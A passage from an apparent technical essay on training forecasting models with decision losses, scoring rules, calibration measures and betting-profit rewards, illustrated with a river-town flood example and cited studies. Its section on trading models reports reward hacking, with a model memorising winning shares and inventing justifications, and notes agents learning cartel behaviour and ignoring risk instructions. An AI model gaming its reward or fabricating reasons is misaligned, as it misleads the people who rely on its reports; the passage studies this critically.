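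One remedy is to smooth the decision during training. Wilder and colleagues let the planner choose fractions of each option and add a small term that makes the best mix change gradually with the predictions. In the river town, the program could pretend that the town puts up a fraction s of its protection, where

s = 1/(1 + e^(−(q − 0.10)/τ)).

This fraction rises from near 0 to near 1 as the forecast q passes 10%, and the constant τ sets how gradual the rise is. On days with flood probability p, the average cost then changes with q at the rate

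(1 − 10p) × s(1 − s)/τ.

Training therefore lowers the forecast when p is below 10% and raises it when p is above 10%, as the town would want. But on a day when p is 35%, the smoothed cost keeps falling as the forecast rises to 100%. The true cost is the same for any forecast above 10%, so the reward for overconfidence comes from the smoothing. Reducing τ weakens this effect, but it also flattens the curve away from the threshold, which brings back the original problem.

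Elmachtoub and Grigas instead use a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise and never falls below the user's extra cost compared with perfect foresight. In the river town, their formula gives a penalty of 11 − 20q for a flood and 20q − 1 for a dry day, with negative values counted as zero. They prove that minimising the surrogate leads to the best decisions under certain conditions, including that the uncertain costs vary symmetrically around their average.

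The surrogate fails for flood losses, which are far from symmetric. On a 35% day, the average surrogate loss is 5.3 for an honest forecast and 3.5 for a forecast of 5%, which is the best report on both kinds of day. A flexible model trained this way would forecast 5% every morning, and the town would never protect itself. A different surrogate, the hinge loss used in support vector machines, gives the right threshold if the developer weights flood errors nine times as heavily as dry-day errors. However, it produces a score whose sign indicates whether to protect, not a probability.

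Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only the cost of each attempt, not its gradient. Suppose half the forecasts in a group fall above 10% and half below. In a flood, the higher forecasts cost 1 and the lower ones 10, so the higher ones have an advantage of +4.5 over the group's average. On a dry day, their advantage is −0.5. On 35% days this averages

0.35 × 4.5 − 0.65 × 0.5 = +1.25,

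and on 5% days it averages −0.25, so training moves the forecasts to the correct side of the threshold in both cases.

Standard GRPO would undo this, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes the nine-to-one ratio of costs. The effective threshold becomes 50%, and the town again goes unprotected every day. Even without the division, the model learns nothing from a question when all its forecasts fall on the same side of the threshold, because they all lead to the same decision and so the same loss.

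### What one user's loss leaves out

The table adds a third user to the two towns. A riverside farm pays 2.50 for protection and loses 10 in an unprotected flood, so its threshold is 25%. The last three columns give each user's average daily cost.

| Forecast on the two kinds of day | Brier score | River town (threshold 10%) | Farm (25%) | Neighbouring town (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 35% (honest) | 0.138 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
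| 12% and 35% | 0.140 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 9% and 60% | 0.170 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| 5% and 11% | 0.166 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 20% every day | 0.160 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Forecasts of 12% and 35% have almost as good a Brier score as honest ones, but they lead the river town to protect itself every day. Forecasts of 9% and 60% have a worse Brier score than always forecasting the base rate, yet they lead to the best possible decisions for the town. A developer whose only customer is the town would be right to prefer the 9% and 60% forecasts.

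The drawback is that training on the river town's loss can leave the model's forecasts for the 35% days anywhere from 11% to 99%, because the loss is the same throughout that range. If they settle at 11%, the farm never protects itself and pays 2.00 a day instead of 1.50. If they settle at 60%, the neighbouring town protects itself on half of all days, although it never should.

Even the river town could end up paying more than it needs to if its costs changed. Suppose the price of protection doubles to 2, which raises the threshold to 20%. With honest forecasts, the town would still protect itself on the 35% days and pay 1.25 a day. With forecasts of 5% and 11%, it would stop protecting itself and pay 2.00 a day.

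### Guarantees for more than one user

A company that sells forecasts often can't know its customers' loss functions. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that estimates the probabilities of skin diseases from a photograph. Its customers have different treatments available, and a customer's options can change over time. Researchers have proposed several measures that protect more users than a single decision loss does. These measures all assume that users take the best action for the forecast they receive.

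| Measure | Requirement | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Decision calibration | Within a chosen collection of users, the average loss calculated from the forecasts equals the average loss suffered, under every rule for acting that is best for someone in the collection | No user gains by borrowing another's rule, and each knows its average loss in advance |
| U-calibration | No user with limited stakes could have gained by taking one fixed action throughout | Nobody does worse than with the base rate |
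| Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) of zero | No user with limited stakes would gain if the observed frequencies replaced the stated probabilities | Everyone can safely treat the forecasts as true probabilities |
| Omniprediction | Each user in a large family loses no more, within a small margin, than under the best rule for that user in a benchmark set | One model can serve users who would otherwise each need their own |

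Zhao and colleagues introduced decision calibration. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call the corresponding guarantees of ordinary calibration "no regrets" and "no surprises". With forecasts of 9% and 60%, the river town has no regrets but is surprised. It expects to lose 0.90 on each unprotected day and pay 1 on each protected day, an average of 0.95, when its true average is 0.75. The town loses less than it expected, but if it set its budget by the forecasts, it would set aside too much. Zhao and colleagues caution that the guarantees apply to averages over a population, not to individual cases.

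The protection also depends on which users the developer includes. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are decision calibrated for the river town alone, because a protected day costs 1 whatever the chance of a flood. They remain decision calibrated if the developer adds the neighbouring town, even though it pays 2.75 a day when it could pay 2.00. The neighbour has no regrets in the formal sense because both towns' rules call for action at a forecast of 99%. The error becomes detectable if the developer adds a user with a threshold above 99%, who would never act on these forecasts. Under that user's rule, the neighbour would expect to lose 5.20 a day but would actually lose 2.00.

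If the collection includes every possible loss, decision calibration for yes-or-no events is the same as ordinary calibration. With many possible outcomes, full calibration is impractical because the data needed to check it can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit the number of actions each user can choose from, which makes the task feasible. Their method for adjusting an existing model's forecasts led to better decisions than existing methods did on skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They also show that a common, weaker form of calibration, which checks only the probability of the most likely answer, protects users who either accept that answer or take a fixed loss for saying "I don't know". The confidence targets discussed earlier serve such users.

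Kleinberg and colleagues proposed U-calibration in 2023 as a minimum standard for a forecaster that doesn't know its users. Hu and Wu (2024) show in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that a badly miscalibrated forecaster can meet it. A forecaster that states 25% before events that never happen and 75% before events that always happen has a U-calibration error of zero, since no user would do better with the base rate of 50%. The same is true of the forecaster that states 12% and 35%. The river town's daily loss is 0.25 higher with its forecasts than with honest ones, but no higher than with the base rate. Forecasts of 9% and 60% fail the test because the neighbouring town would do better with the base rate.

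Hu and Wu's measure, CDL, is stricter. A single user's loss from miscalibration is the regret that Foster and Hart link to calibration error. CDL is the largest such loss across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and it is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts. It always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. The forecaster that states 12% and 35% has an ECE of 0.035, so a user whose costs range from 0 to 10 can lose at most 2 × 0.035 × 10 = 0.70 a day by trusting it. The river town loses 0.25 a day.

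The gap between the two bounds is wide because the harm depends on how the forecasts are spread out. Gopalan and Hu's (2025) survey of calibration theory, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describes a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance to events that happen slightly more often. If the true frequency is 55%, the ECE is 0.05 and the CDL is 0.10, because a user with a threshold just above 50% makes the wrong choice every time. A second forecaster also has an ECE of 0.05, but the forecasts are spread almost evenly from 5% to 100%, each 5 points too high. Any given threshold then lies between the forecast and the true frequency only about one time in twenty, so the CDL is about 0.0025.

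Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate CDL for an arbitrary forecaster, even roughly. A forecaster can state infinitely many different probabilities, and each might need its own correction. Estimation becomes feasible if we consider only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order, as several standard recalibration methods do.

### Calibrated but uninformative

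Gopalan and Hu prove that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when every user with no other information does best by trusting its forecasts. Calibrated forecasts are therefore safe to act on, but they may not be informative. A forecaster that states 20% every day satisfies decision calibration and U-calibration and has a CDL of zero, but the river town pays 1.00 a day using its forecasts, compared with 0.75 using honest daily forecasts.

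A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Hu and Wu's algorithm chooses each forecast using only past forecasts and outcomes, plus some randomness. Its expected CDL over T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, even against an adversary who knows the algorithm and picks outcomes to make it look miscalibrated. After enough rounds, no user loses much by trusting the forecasts, though they may contain no useful information about tomorrow's weather.

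A more informative forecaster can also be better for everyone despite some miscalibration. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, describe a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%. Another says 100% before 99% of the rainy days and 0% before 99% of the dry days. On the remaining days it says 49% when the true chance is 51%, or 51% when the true chance is 49%. Only the first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but no user does worse with the second, and many do much better.

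Omniprediction requires forecasts to be informative as well as safe. Suppose the benchmark set includes the rule "protect when the gauge upstream passes three metres", and this rule saves the river town money. The forecaster that states 20% every day then fails, because the town would do better by following the rule. Gopalan and Hu explain that a developer can achieve omniprediction by making forecasts calibrated within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. A set of poor rules is easy to match, so forecasts that match it may carry little information.

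### Rankings that change with the decision

Weather forecasts show how much the choice of user can matter in practice. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared the European Centre's conventional ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine learning model, on forecasts for 2021. Each system produced 50 possible futures up to 15 days ahead, and the researchers simulated users who chose the action with the lowest expected loss across those futures.

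In one task, a grower decides whether to protect plants from frost. Unprotected plants die below a critical temperature and are safe at three degrees or more above it, with partial losses in between. Unnecessary protection also costs money. The researchers varied the critical temperature from −4°C to 4°C and the relative cost of failing to protect plants and protecting them unnecessarily.

In forecasts 15 days ahead, the two systems performed similarly on the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure that adds up Brier scores over every possible temperature threshold. But ArchesWeatherGen reduced costs by up to 15% for growers of hardy plants, which have low critical temperatures, and raised them by up to 11% for growers of sensitive ones. In a second task, issuing heat warnings ten days ahead, it reduced costs by up to 9% when the critical temperature was high.

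The systems differed little in a third task, in which a wind farm promises to deliver one of several amounts of power. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds and its loss penalises errors similarly across that range, so the task tests much the same thing as a general score.

The study also measures how far each user's expected cost was from the actual cost, but it takes the absolute gap for each forecast before averaging. This rewards overconfidence, just as scoring forecasts by their distance from the outcome does. On one of the river town's 5% days, an unprotected user who expects no loss would have a smaller average gap than one who expects the true average of 0.50. The actual costs are better evidence, but they also have limits. The researchers invented the cost functions for illustration and checked each system against a different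 record of the actual weather. They also trained neither system on a decision loss, which they leave to future work.

Feng and colleagues found similar reversals among language models. They asked four inexpensive models for the probability that it would rain or that the price of Bitcoin would rise. For each pair of models, they then looked for the decisions in which each had its largest advantage over the other. To make decisions comparable, they let the payoff from any action differ by at most 1 between outcomes. On one rain question, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a better Brier score than Qwen-Plus (0.232 against 0.252) but a slightly worse ECE (0.365 against 0.358). Gemini's largest advantage over Qwen was 0.215, for a user with a threshold of 65%, and Qwen's largest advantage over Gemini was 0.082, for a user with a threshold of 23%.

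On a question about whether Bitcoin would rise by at least $100, Gemini and GPT-4o mini had almost identical Brier scores and similar ECEs. Gemini's largest advantage was 0.118 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.042, so a provider that knew nothing about its users would have some reason to choose Gemini. But both Brier scores were about 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, so a sensible provider wouldn't use either model.

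Feng and colleagues' most practical result concerns recalibration, in which a developer adjusts a finished model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. They tested six common methods and found that several often made forecasts less useful for some decision, even when they reduced the ECE. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more extreme or all of them less extreme, left some user more than 0.05 worse off in nearly half of the cases. Histogram binning, which gives all forecasts in a range the same value, did so in about 30%. Merging forecasts can discard information. If a developer replaced the forecasts of 12% and 35% with 20% every day, calibration would become perfect, but the farm's cost would rise from 1.50 to 2.00.

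*Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (Wright, 2026) weights calibration errors by their effect on a trader's decisions. An overconfident forecast leads the trader to take large positions and pay more in fees. The method adjusts existing forecasts and gives the most weight to errors that would change a trade when trading is expensive. It uses a smooth approximation because fixed fees create the same flat stretches and jumps as the river town's threshold.

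In a simulation of minute-by-minute trading in stock index futures during December 2025, the method reduced the average loss per decision by about 1.1 millionths compared with unadjusted forecasts. Ordinary recalibration achieved about four-fifths of this reduction, and weighting by decisions added the rest. All three versions lost money. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often trades ran into limits, with a fall from 16.0% to 5.1% in one place and from 10.9% to 0.2% in another, and it contains unfilled placeholders for some results. The paper is weak evidence for anything beyond the value of ordinary recalibration.

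### Known costs or unknown users

The case for training on a known user's loss is strongest when a simple model informs a complicated decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas tested their surrogate loss on shortest routes and investment portfolios, and found the largest gains when the model was too simple to fit the data. Wilder and colleagues found that more accurate predictions did not reliably lead to better decisions. If a delivery company plans its routes automatically every night, measures its costs well, and is the only user of its forecasts, it has little reason to improve their accuracy in ways that never change a route.

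Defenders of a general score can reply that large language models are not simple in this sense. Tailored scores helped Buja's rigid models, but the narrow beta reward made a large language model worse even for its intended users. A loss with a single threshold is even narrower, so it would probably waste more of the training data.

General scores also protect against mistakes about costs. Suppose the river town tells the developer that a flood costs 2.50 when it really costs 10. The threshold then appears to be 40%, which is above the chance of a flood on both the 5% days and the 35% days. A model trained on that loss could state 5% every morning without penalty. If the town later discovered its mistake, it would need a new model, whereas with honest forecasts of 5% and 35% it would only need to change its threshold. Such mistakes are easy to make because few organisations write their costs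 down. Raeth and Ludwig found no weather decision that anyone had explicitly formulated as a cost function, and they note that real ones may be commercially or politically sensitive.

The weather results still count against relying on a general score alone, since growers with different plants needed different forecasting systems. One response is to train models on a general score, then choose the one that gives the user the lowest costs. This requires a long test record, because the user's costs differ between two models only on days when the models would lead the user to act differently.

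A developer can also combine the two losses. Adding a proper score to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper score, so only honest forecasts minimize the expected penalty. For example, the penalty could be the Brier score plus a tenth of the river town's daily cost. It averages about 0.21 for honest forecasts, 0.24 for forecasts of 12% and 35%, and 0.24 for forecasts of 9% and 60%. The Brier term also provides a gradient where the town's cost is flat, and it gives a forecast of 11% a different penalty from one of 99%. Feng and colleagues tried a related mixture for recalibration, adding a penalty for lost decision value to the usual log score. The mixture consistently reduced the harm, most clearly for temperature scaling.

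## Betting profit as the reward

A bettor is a user whose decision threshold is public, because the price of the bet sets it. The standard contract on a prediction market pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not (Crane and Strumpf, 2026, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*). Suppose a contract on a flood in the river town costs 20 cents. The buyer gains 80 cents if the flood comes and loses 20 cents if it doesn't, so buying is profitable on average when the chance of a flood is above 20%. Someone who thinks the chance is lower can buy the opposite contract, which costs about 80 cents and pays $1 if there is no flood.

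If the true probability is p and the price is q, each "yes" contract earns p − q on average. On a day when p is 35%, a contract gains an average of 15 cents if bought at 20 cents, breaks even at 35 cents and loses 15 cents at 50 cents. Profit therefore depends on how wrong the market is as well as how good the forecast is.

A forecaster's betting profit depends heavily on the market. Crane and Strumpf used data from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, to calculate what a trader would have earned in 2024 by betting on a poll-based model's forecasts against Kalshi's prices. With every model, the bets would have lost money in every group of presidential contests and roughly broken even in the Senate races. In 24 House districts, where the contracts had drawn less than $250,000 in total, following FiveThirtyEight's model would have made a profit. All these contests were settled on one election night,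 so they are far from independent tests.

### When the worse forecast makes money

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that scores language models on live Kalshi questions by Brier score, calibration and betting return. They use a small example to show that the first and last of these can disagree. An event has a true probability of 60%, and its contract costs 50 cents. Forecaster A says 45% and forecaster B says 90%. Their expected Brier scores are

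A: 0.6 × 0.55² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.2625

B: 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.90² = 0.33.

A has the better score but considers the contract overpriced, so A bets on "no" and loses 10 cents per contract on average. B buys "yes" and gains 10 cents on average. B is badly overconfident but loses no money by it, because B's forecast of 90% and the true probability of 60% are both above the price. The market's forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, which is better than B's, yet B still makes money betting against the market.

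Prophet Arena calculates returns by staking $1 on every question, on whichever side is better value given the model's forecast. The table shows five of the 23 models that Yang and colleagues tested on 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport. The last column shows the average amount returned per dollar staked.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Returned per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
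| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

Grok-4 ranks second of the five models on Brier score and fourth on return. The returns have a margin of error of 4 to 10 cents, so the order in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance. All five models lost money even though they were better calibrated than the market.

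A perfectly calibrated forecaster can lose money on average when it bets. Suppose an event has a 20% chance on half of all days and an 80% chance on the rest, and the market prices the contract at 30 cents on the first kind of day and 70 cents on the second. A forecaster who can't tell the days apart says 50% every time, which is perfectly calibrated. It buys "yes" at 30 cents when the chance of "yes" is 20%, and "no" at 30 cents when the chance of "no" is 20%. It loses an average of 10 cents per contract because the market price is always closer than its forecast to the true chance.

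### Score gap and divergence

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out how a forecaster who really is better than the market should bet. Their rule takes the size of the bet from a proper scoring rule. For the Brier score, a forecaster who states p when the price is q buys 2(p − q) "yes" contracts, or the same number of "no" contracts if the result is negative. If y is the outcome, 1 or 0, the profit is

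2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)².

Multiplying out both sides confirms this. The term in square brackets is the score gap, the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's. The last term is the divergence, the squared distance between forecast and price. The divergence is never negative, so a forecaster who beats the market on average also makes money on average.

In practice, a large order drives up the price as the bettor buys. Gu and colleagues call the extra cost the liquidity loss and subtract it from the profit. The guarantee holds as long as this loss is no larger than the divergence.

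Every other strictly proper score has its own version of the rule. For a score generated by the curve φ, the bettor buys φ′(p) − φ′(q) contracts. This number is the total weight the score gives to users whose thresholds lie between the price and the forecast, so the bettor in effect buys on behalf of everyone whose decision the new forecast would change. A user with threshold c gains y − c by acting, while the bettor pays only q for each contract and so saves c − q. The divergence is the sum of these savings.

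Some prediction markets remove the savings by selling contracts through an automated market maker, a program that raises the price with each purchase. The bettor does best by buying until the price reaches their own forecast. The liquidity loss then exactly equals the divergence, so the profit equals the score gap. Kalshi and Polymarket instead match buyers with sellers, so a small order can go through entirely at the current price.

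In the Prophet Arena example, B buys 0.8 contracts and earns 8 cents on average. B's score gap is −0.08 and its divergence is 0.16. An honest forecaster who says 60% has a positive score gap but buys only 0.2 contracts and earns 2 cents.

Gu and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial changes such as doubling every bet, theirs is the only kind of strategy that makes an expected profit whenever the forecaster has the better expected score. For a single yes-or-no event, any bet on the side that the forecaster favours will do this, but with three outcomes the sizes of the bets matter. Suppose the forecast is 64%, 32% and 4%, the prices are 80, 10 and 10 cents, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster is badly wrong but slightly closer to the truth than the market. The rule based on the Brier score earns 14 cents on average, while Kelly betting, which divides $1 in proportion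 to the forecast, loses 28 cents.

Bet sizes also matter across several yes-or-no events. Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents. Nine of the events have a 51% chance, but the forecaster says 49%. The tenth has a 56% chance, and the forecaster says 56%. The forecaster's average Brier score beats the market's, yet buying one contract on the side it favors in each event loses an expected 3 cents in total. Bets of 2(p − q) contracts earn an expected half a cent or so, because the forecaster bets most on the tenth event, where it disagrees most with the market and is right.

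### Tests on past forecasts and a live account

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts for Kalshi and Polymarket events. The forecasts came from 18 forecasters, counting the same model with a different prompt as a separate forecaster. The simulation used the prices at which a trader could have bought, but assumed that buying never moved them. The table gives results for six forecasters as percentages of the money staked. The return equals the score gap plus the divergence, apart from rounding.

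| Forecaster | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | 27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | 16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | 15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8% |

Five of the 18 forecasters scored better than the market, and all five earned returns of 26% to 39%. Staking the same amount on every question would have earned them only 2% to 9%. Among the 13 that scored worse than the market, only GPT-5.5 (B) had a return clearly above zero (95% interval 2.3% to 33.3%).

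GPT-5.5 (B)'s forecasts tend to differ from the market price in the right direction but by too much. The table's figures imply that moving only about a quarter of the way from the price to its forecast would have given the best Brier score, slightly better than the market's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro (B), the most profitable forecaster, the best point was about 70% of the way. These fractions would probably help less on new questions, because they were chosen using the same data they were scored on.

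The team then gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. A program updated the prices and the model's forecasts every two hours and adjusted the holdings to match. The account ended with $360.67, a gain of 80%, after 236 completed orders in 129 markets. The win rate was only 50.9%, so the profit came from gains that were larger on average than the losses.

In one of these markets, traders were betting on whether the US president would sign an executive order between 19 and 25 April. The model cut its forecast from about 77% to 31% because an order in the news had been signed on 18 April, a day too early to count. "Yes" still cost 66 cents, so the program bought "no". The president signed no executive orders that week, and the account made $19.23.

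Without its three best and three worst trades, the account's return falls from 80% to 24.2%. The researchers say the trial was meant to check whether the method could survive real fees and thin markets, not to show that it was reliably profitable. One of the paper's authors works for the research arm of Kalshi, an exchange that charges fees on trades and so benefits if people believe good forecasters can make money there. The program could sell before a question resolved, so the trial also rewarded it for predicting the next price, whatever eventually happened.

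### What training on profit would teach

Gu and colleagues take the forecasts as given and ask how to bet on them. But when a developer uses profit as a training reward, the model will adapt its forecasts to whatever earns the most under the betting rule. The table shows the average result of each forecast under four betting rules, using the earlier event with a true chance of 60% and a price of 50 cents. The last two columns show the average change in the logarithm of the bettor's wealth.

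| Forecast | One contract | 2(p − q) contracts | Kelly | Quarter Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.025 | −0.005 |
| 60% | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.020 | +0.009 |
| 90% | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.291 | +0.020 |
| 100% | +0.10 | +0.10 | −∞ | +0.019 |

Profit from a fixed stake rewards the model only for being on the right side of the price, so every probability on that side earns the same reward. If every contract cost 50 cents, this reward would be equivalent to hit rate. Levinstein's ticket example shows that averaging over random prices would recover the Brier score. But market prices aren't random, and a model that can see the price earns nothing extra for a forecast that would also be on the right side of other prices.

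Standard GRPO would discard even the price, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of wins and losses. When the chance of a flood is 35% and the flood contract costs 20 cents, "yes" is the better bet but "no" wins more often, so the model learns to buy "no" and loses an average of 15 cents per contract.

Profit is also a weak training signal when the market is accurate. If the true chance is 35% and the price is 33 cents, buying "yes" earns 2 cents on average, but the profit on a single bet has a standard deviation of 48 cents. The standard error of the average profit falls to 2 cents only after about 570 independent bets.

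Making the bet proportional to the disagreement, as Gu and colleagues do, rewards exaggeration. The expected profit is 2(p − q) times the amount by which the true probability exceeds the price. This is linear in p, so the best report is 100% whenever the event is underpriced and 0% whenever it is overpriced. Although the rule makes money for honest forecasters, it is therefore a bad reward for training them. Subtracting the divergence, as an automated market maker does, fixes this by leaving only the score gap. The market's score is the same for every attempt at a question, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The model then gets exactly the same updates as it would from the Brier score. The prices add nothing to the reward, though they may still be useful evidence.

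Kelly betting, which John Kelly described in 1956, restores the incentive to be honest by rewarding the logarithm of wealth. Yang and colleagues show that to maximize this reward, a bettor should divide all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their own probabilities, whatever the price. If the market price of "yes" is q, a forecaster who states probability p ends up with p/q times their starting wealth if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) times if it does not. The logarithm of either ratio is the forecaster's log score minus the market's, so the reward is strictly proper.

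It also has the log score's unlimited penalty. Someone who bets this way on forecasts of 90%, when the true chance is 60% and the price is 50 cents, gains 16% per bet on average. Ten such bets in a row turn $100 into about $441 on average. But the typical run has six wins and four losses, which leaves $5.44. The average is high because a few bettors win enormous amounts, while most lose nearly everything. An honest forecaster with the same six wins and four losses would have $122.

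Seventeen of the 18 forecasters that Gu and colleagues tested lost all their money under their version of Kelly betting. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished with more than 13 times what it started with. These results probably exaggerate the danger. The formula printed in the paper stakes |p − q|/(1 − q) of the bettor's wealth, where p is the forecast and q is the price. This is correct for "yes" bets, but for "no" bets the denominator should be q. With a forecast of 60% and a price of 90 cents, the printed formula stakes three times the bettor's wealth, while Kelly's rule stakes a third of it. Kelly's rule never stakes more than the bettor has in a yes-or-no market, but the printed formula can, and the paper allows bettors to borrow the difference.

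Practitioners often protect themselves by staking only a fraction of what Kelly's rule suggests. Staking a quarter as much has the same effect as moving the forecast three-quarters of the way to the price and then following the rule in full. In the table, that turns a reckless 90% into a sensible 60%. But if quarter Kelly were the training reward, it would train the model to report 90% when its actual estimate is 60%, because the higher report cancels out the reduction in the stake. Reducing the stake therefore works only if the developer does it after training.

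### Models trained on trading returns

The 14-billion-parameter forecaster that made money in simulated Polymarket trading was trained on Brier scores, not profit. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, falling or flat, rewarding it for correct answers and correct formatting. The trained model was significantly more accurate than the original but earned less in simulated trading. They attribute this to the reward, which ignores how far the price moves. A trader who is right about six small moves and wrong about four large ones can lose money despite being right most of the time.

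In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose a portfolio of Chinese shares from a daily summary of news and market data. The reward was how far the portfolio beat the market index over the next ten days. They report that this kind of training leads to reward hacking, in which the model memorises the shares that did well during the training period and produces made-up reasons for picking them. Noise makes the problem worse because a lucky pick gets the same reward as a well-founded one.

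Their remedy is a second language model that checks whether the evidence, the reasoning and the chosen shares fit together, and gives a score s between 0 and 1. In the version that generalised best from Chinese to US shares, the reward multiplies a positive return by 0.5 + s and a negative return by 2 − s. With a score of 0, a gain therefore counts half and a loss counts double. Sun and colleagues found that this reduced reward hacking, though the test period lasted only four months.

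A side effect of the formula is that gains count for more than losses once s is above 0.75. If the argument earns full marks, an even chance of gaining or losing 10% has an average reward of +2.5 points, so the model earns most by writing a convincing case for a volatile share. Sun and colleagues also use standard GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation. They credit this normalisation with removing the general movement of the market, but the subtraction alone does that. The division can bring back the fault in *The Losing Winner*. If a group contains only two different portfolios, it favours the one that wins more often, even if that portfolio's losses are much larger than its gains.

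*Trading-R1* (2025) builds caution into the reward instead. The model makes a call on a five-step scale from selling to buying, and the reward depends on how the share then performs against the market. Wrong calls lose more reward than equally large right ones gain, and holding is rewarded only if the share stays close to the market. The larger penalty determines how sure the model should be before it takes a side. If wrong calls lose twice as much, it should be more than two-thirds sure, leaving aside trading costs and the rule for holding. This teaches the model when to trade, but its call doesn't show whether it was 70% or 95% sure.

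Profit can also depend on the other traders a model meets. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained language-model agents in simulated markets where they traded an asset or set prices. The agents learned behaviour that was profitable against their training rivals, but only if it was of a kind they already readily tried. Some came to enforce a cartel as a by-product, while others only held back to avoid retaliation, and market results alone could not distinguish the two. A reward based on trading profit may therefore teach a model to respond to its competitors as well as to judge events.

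### Separating the forecast from the trade

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Raven-Agent, in which a language model estimates the probability and ordinary code decides whether to bet and how much. The code ranks possible bets by expected return per month, because money tied up in a question that resolves slowly can't be used elsewhere. It keeps the best four and stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount on each, within fixed limits on single bets, related bets and total exposure. It also closes positions that lose too much and stops opening new ones if the account falls too far.

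They prefer code to written instructions partly because of Prediction Arena, an experiment in which six leading models each controlled a $10,000 account on Kalshi for 57 days. Each model lost between 16% and 31% of its account. The models often ignored the advice about risk in their prompts, but the limits built into the software worked.

To test the betting rules alone, Wang and colleagues replayed a set of past Polymarket decisions with the same forecasts and prices each time. They held each bet until its question resolved, or valued it at the current price if the question was still open.

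| Betting rule | Bets | Staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every apparent bargain | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Stakes in proportion to p − q | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 where p − q is above 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Raven-Agent's filters and stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always saying 50%. Staking more on larger disagreements therefore magnified the model's mistakes. Gu and colleagues' guarantee applies only to forecasters who beat the market, so this result doesn't contradict it. Raven-Agent's filters removed 16 of the bets, and its bet sizing then turned a small loss on the other 42 into a gain. Quarter Kelly also shifts money towards favourites. For the same 10-point disagreement, it stakes four times as much on a contract that costs 80 cents as on one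 that costs 20 cents, whereas proportional staking stakes the same amount on both.

The 42 bets varied in size, so a few of them could account for the whole gain, and Wang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. In live trading, Raven-Agent had made $53.92 over 20 predictions and still held $251 in open positions. That record is too short to separate skill from luck.

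## Rewarding advice by what the user does with it

Raven-Agent's code follows fixed rules, so its developers know what it will do with each forecast, but people are less predictable. The decision losses discussed earlier assume that users take the best action for the forecast they receive, but a real user may ignore or misread a 35% flood warning. A developer who wants advice that works for real people can instead reward the adviser for what people do after reading it.

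Such a reward can favour distorted forecasts. Suppose the river town's mayor puts up the barriers only when the forecast is above 50%, although the town's costs imply a threshold of 10%. On a day when the chance of a flood is 35%, an honest forecast leaves the town unprotected, at an expected cost of 3.50. If the forecast is 60%, the mayor puts up the barriers, at a cost of 1. An adviser rewarded for lowering the town's costs would therefore learn to forecast 60%, which helps this town but misleads the neighbouring one, where 50% is the right threshold. If the mayor used the right threshold, an honest forecast would do as well as any other.

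### Learning from human choices

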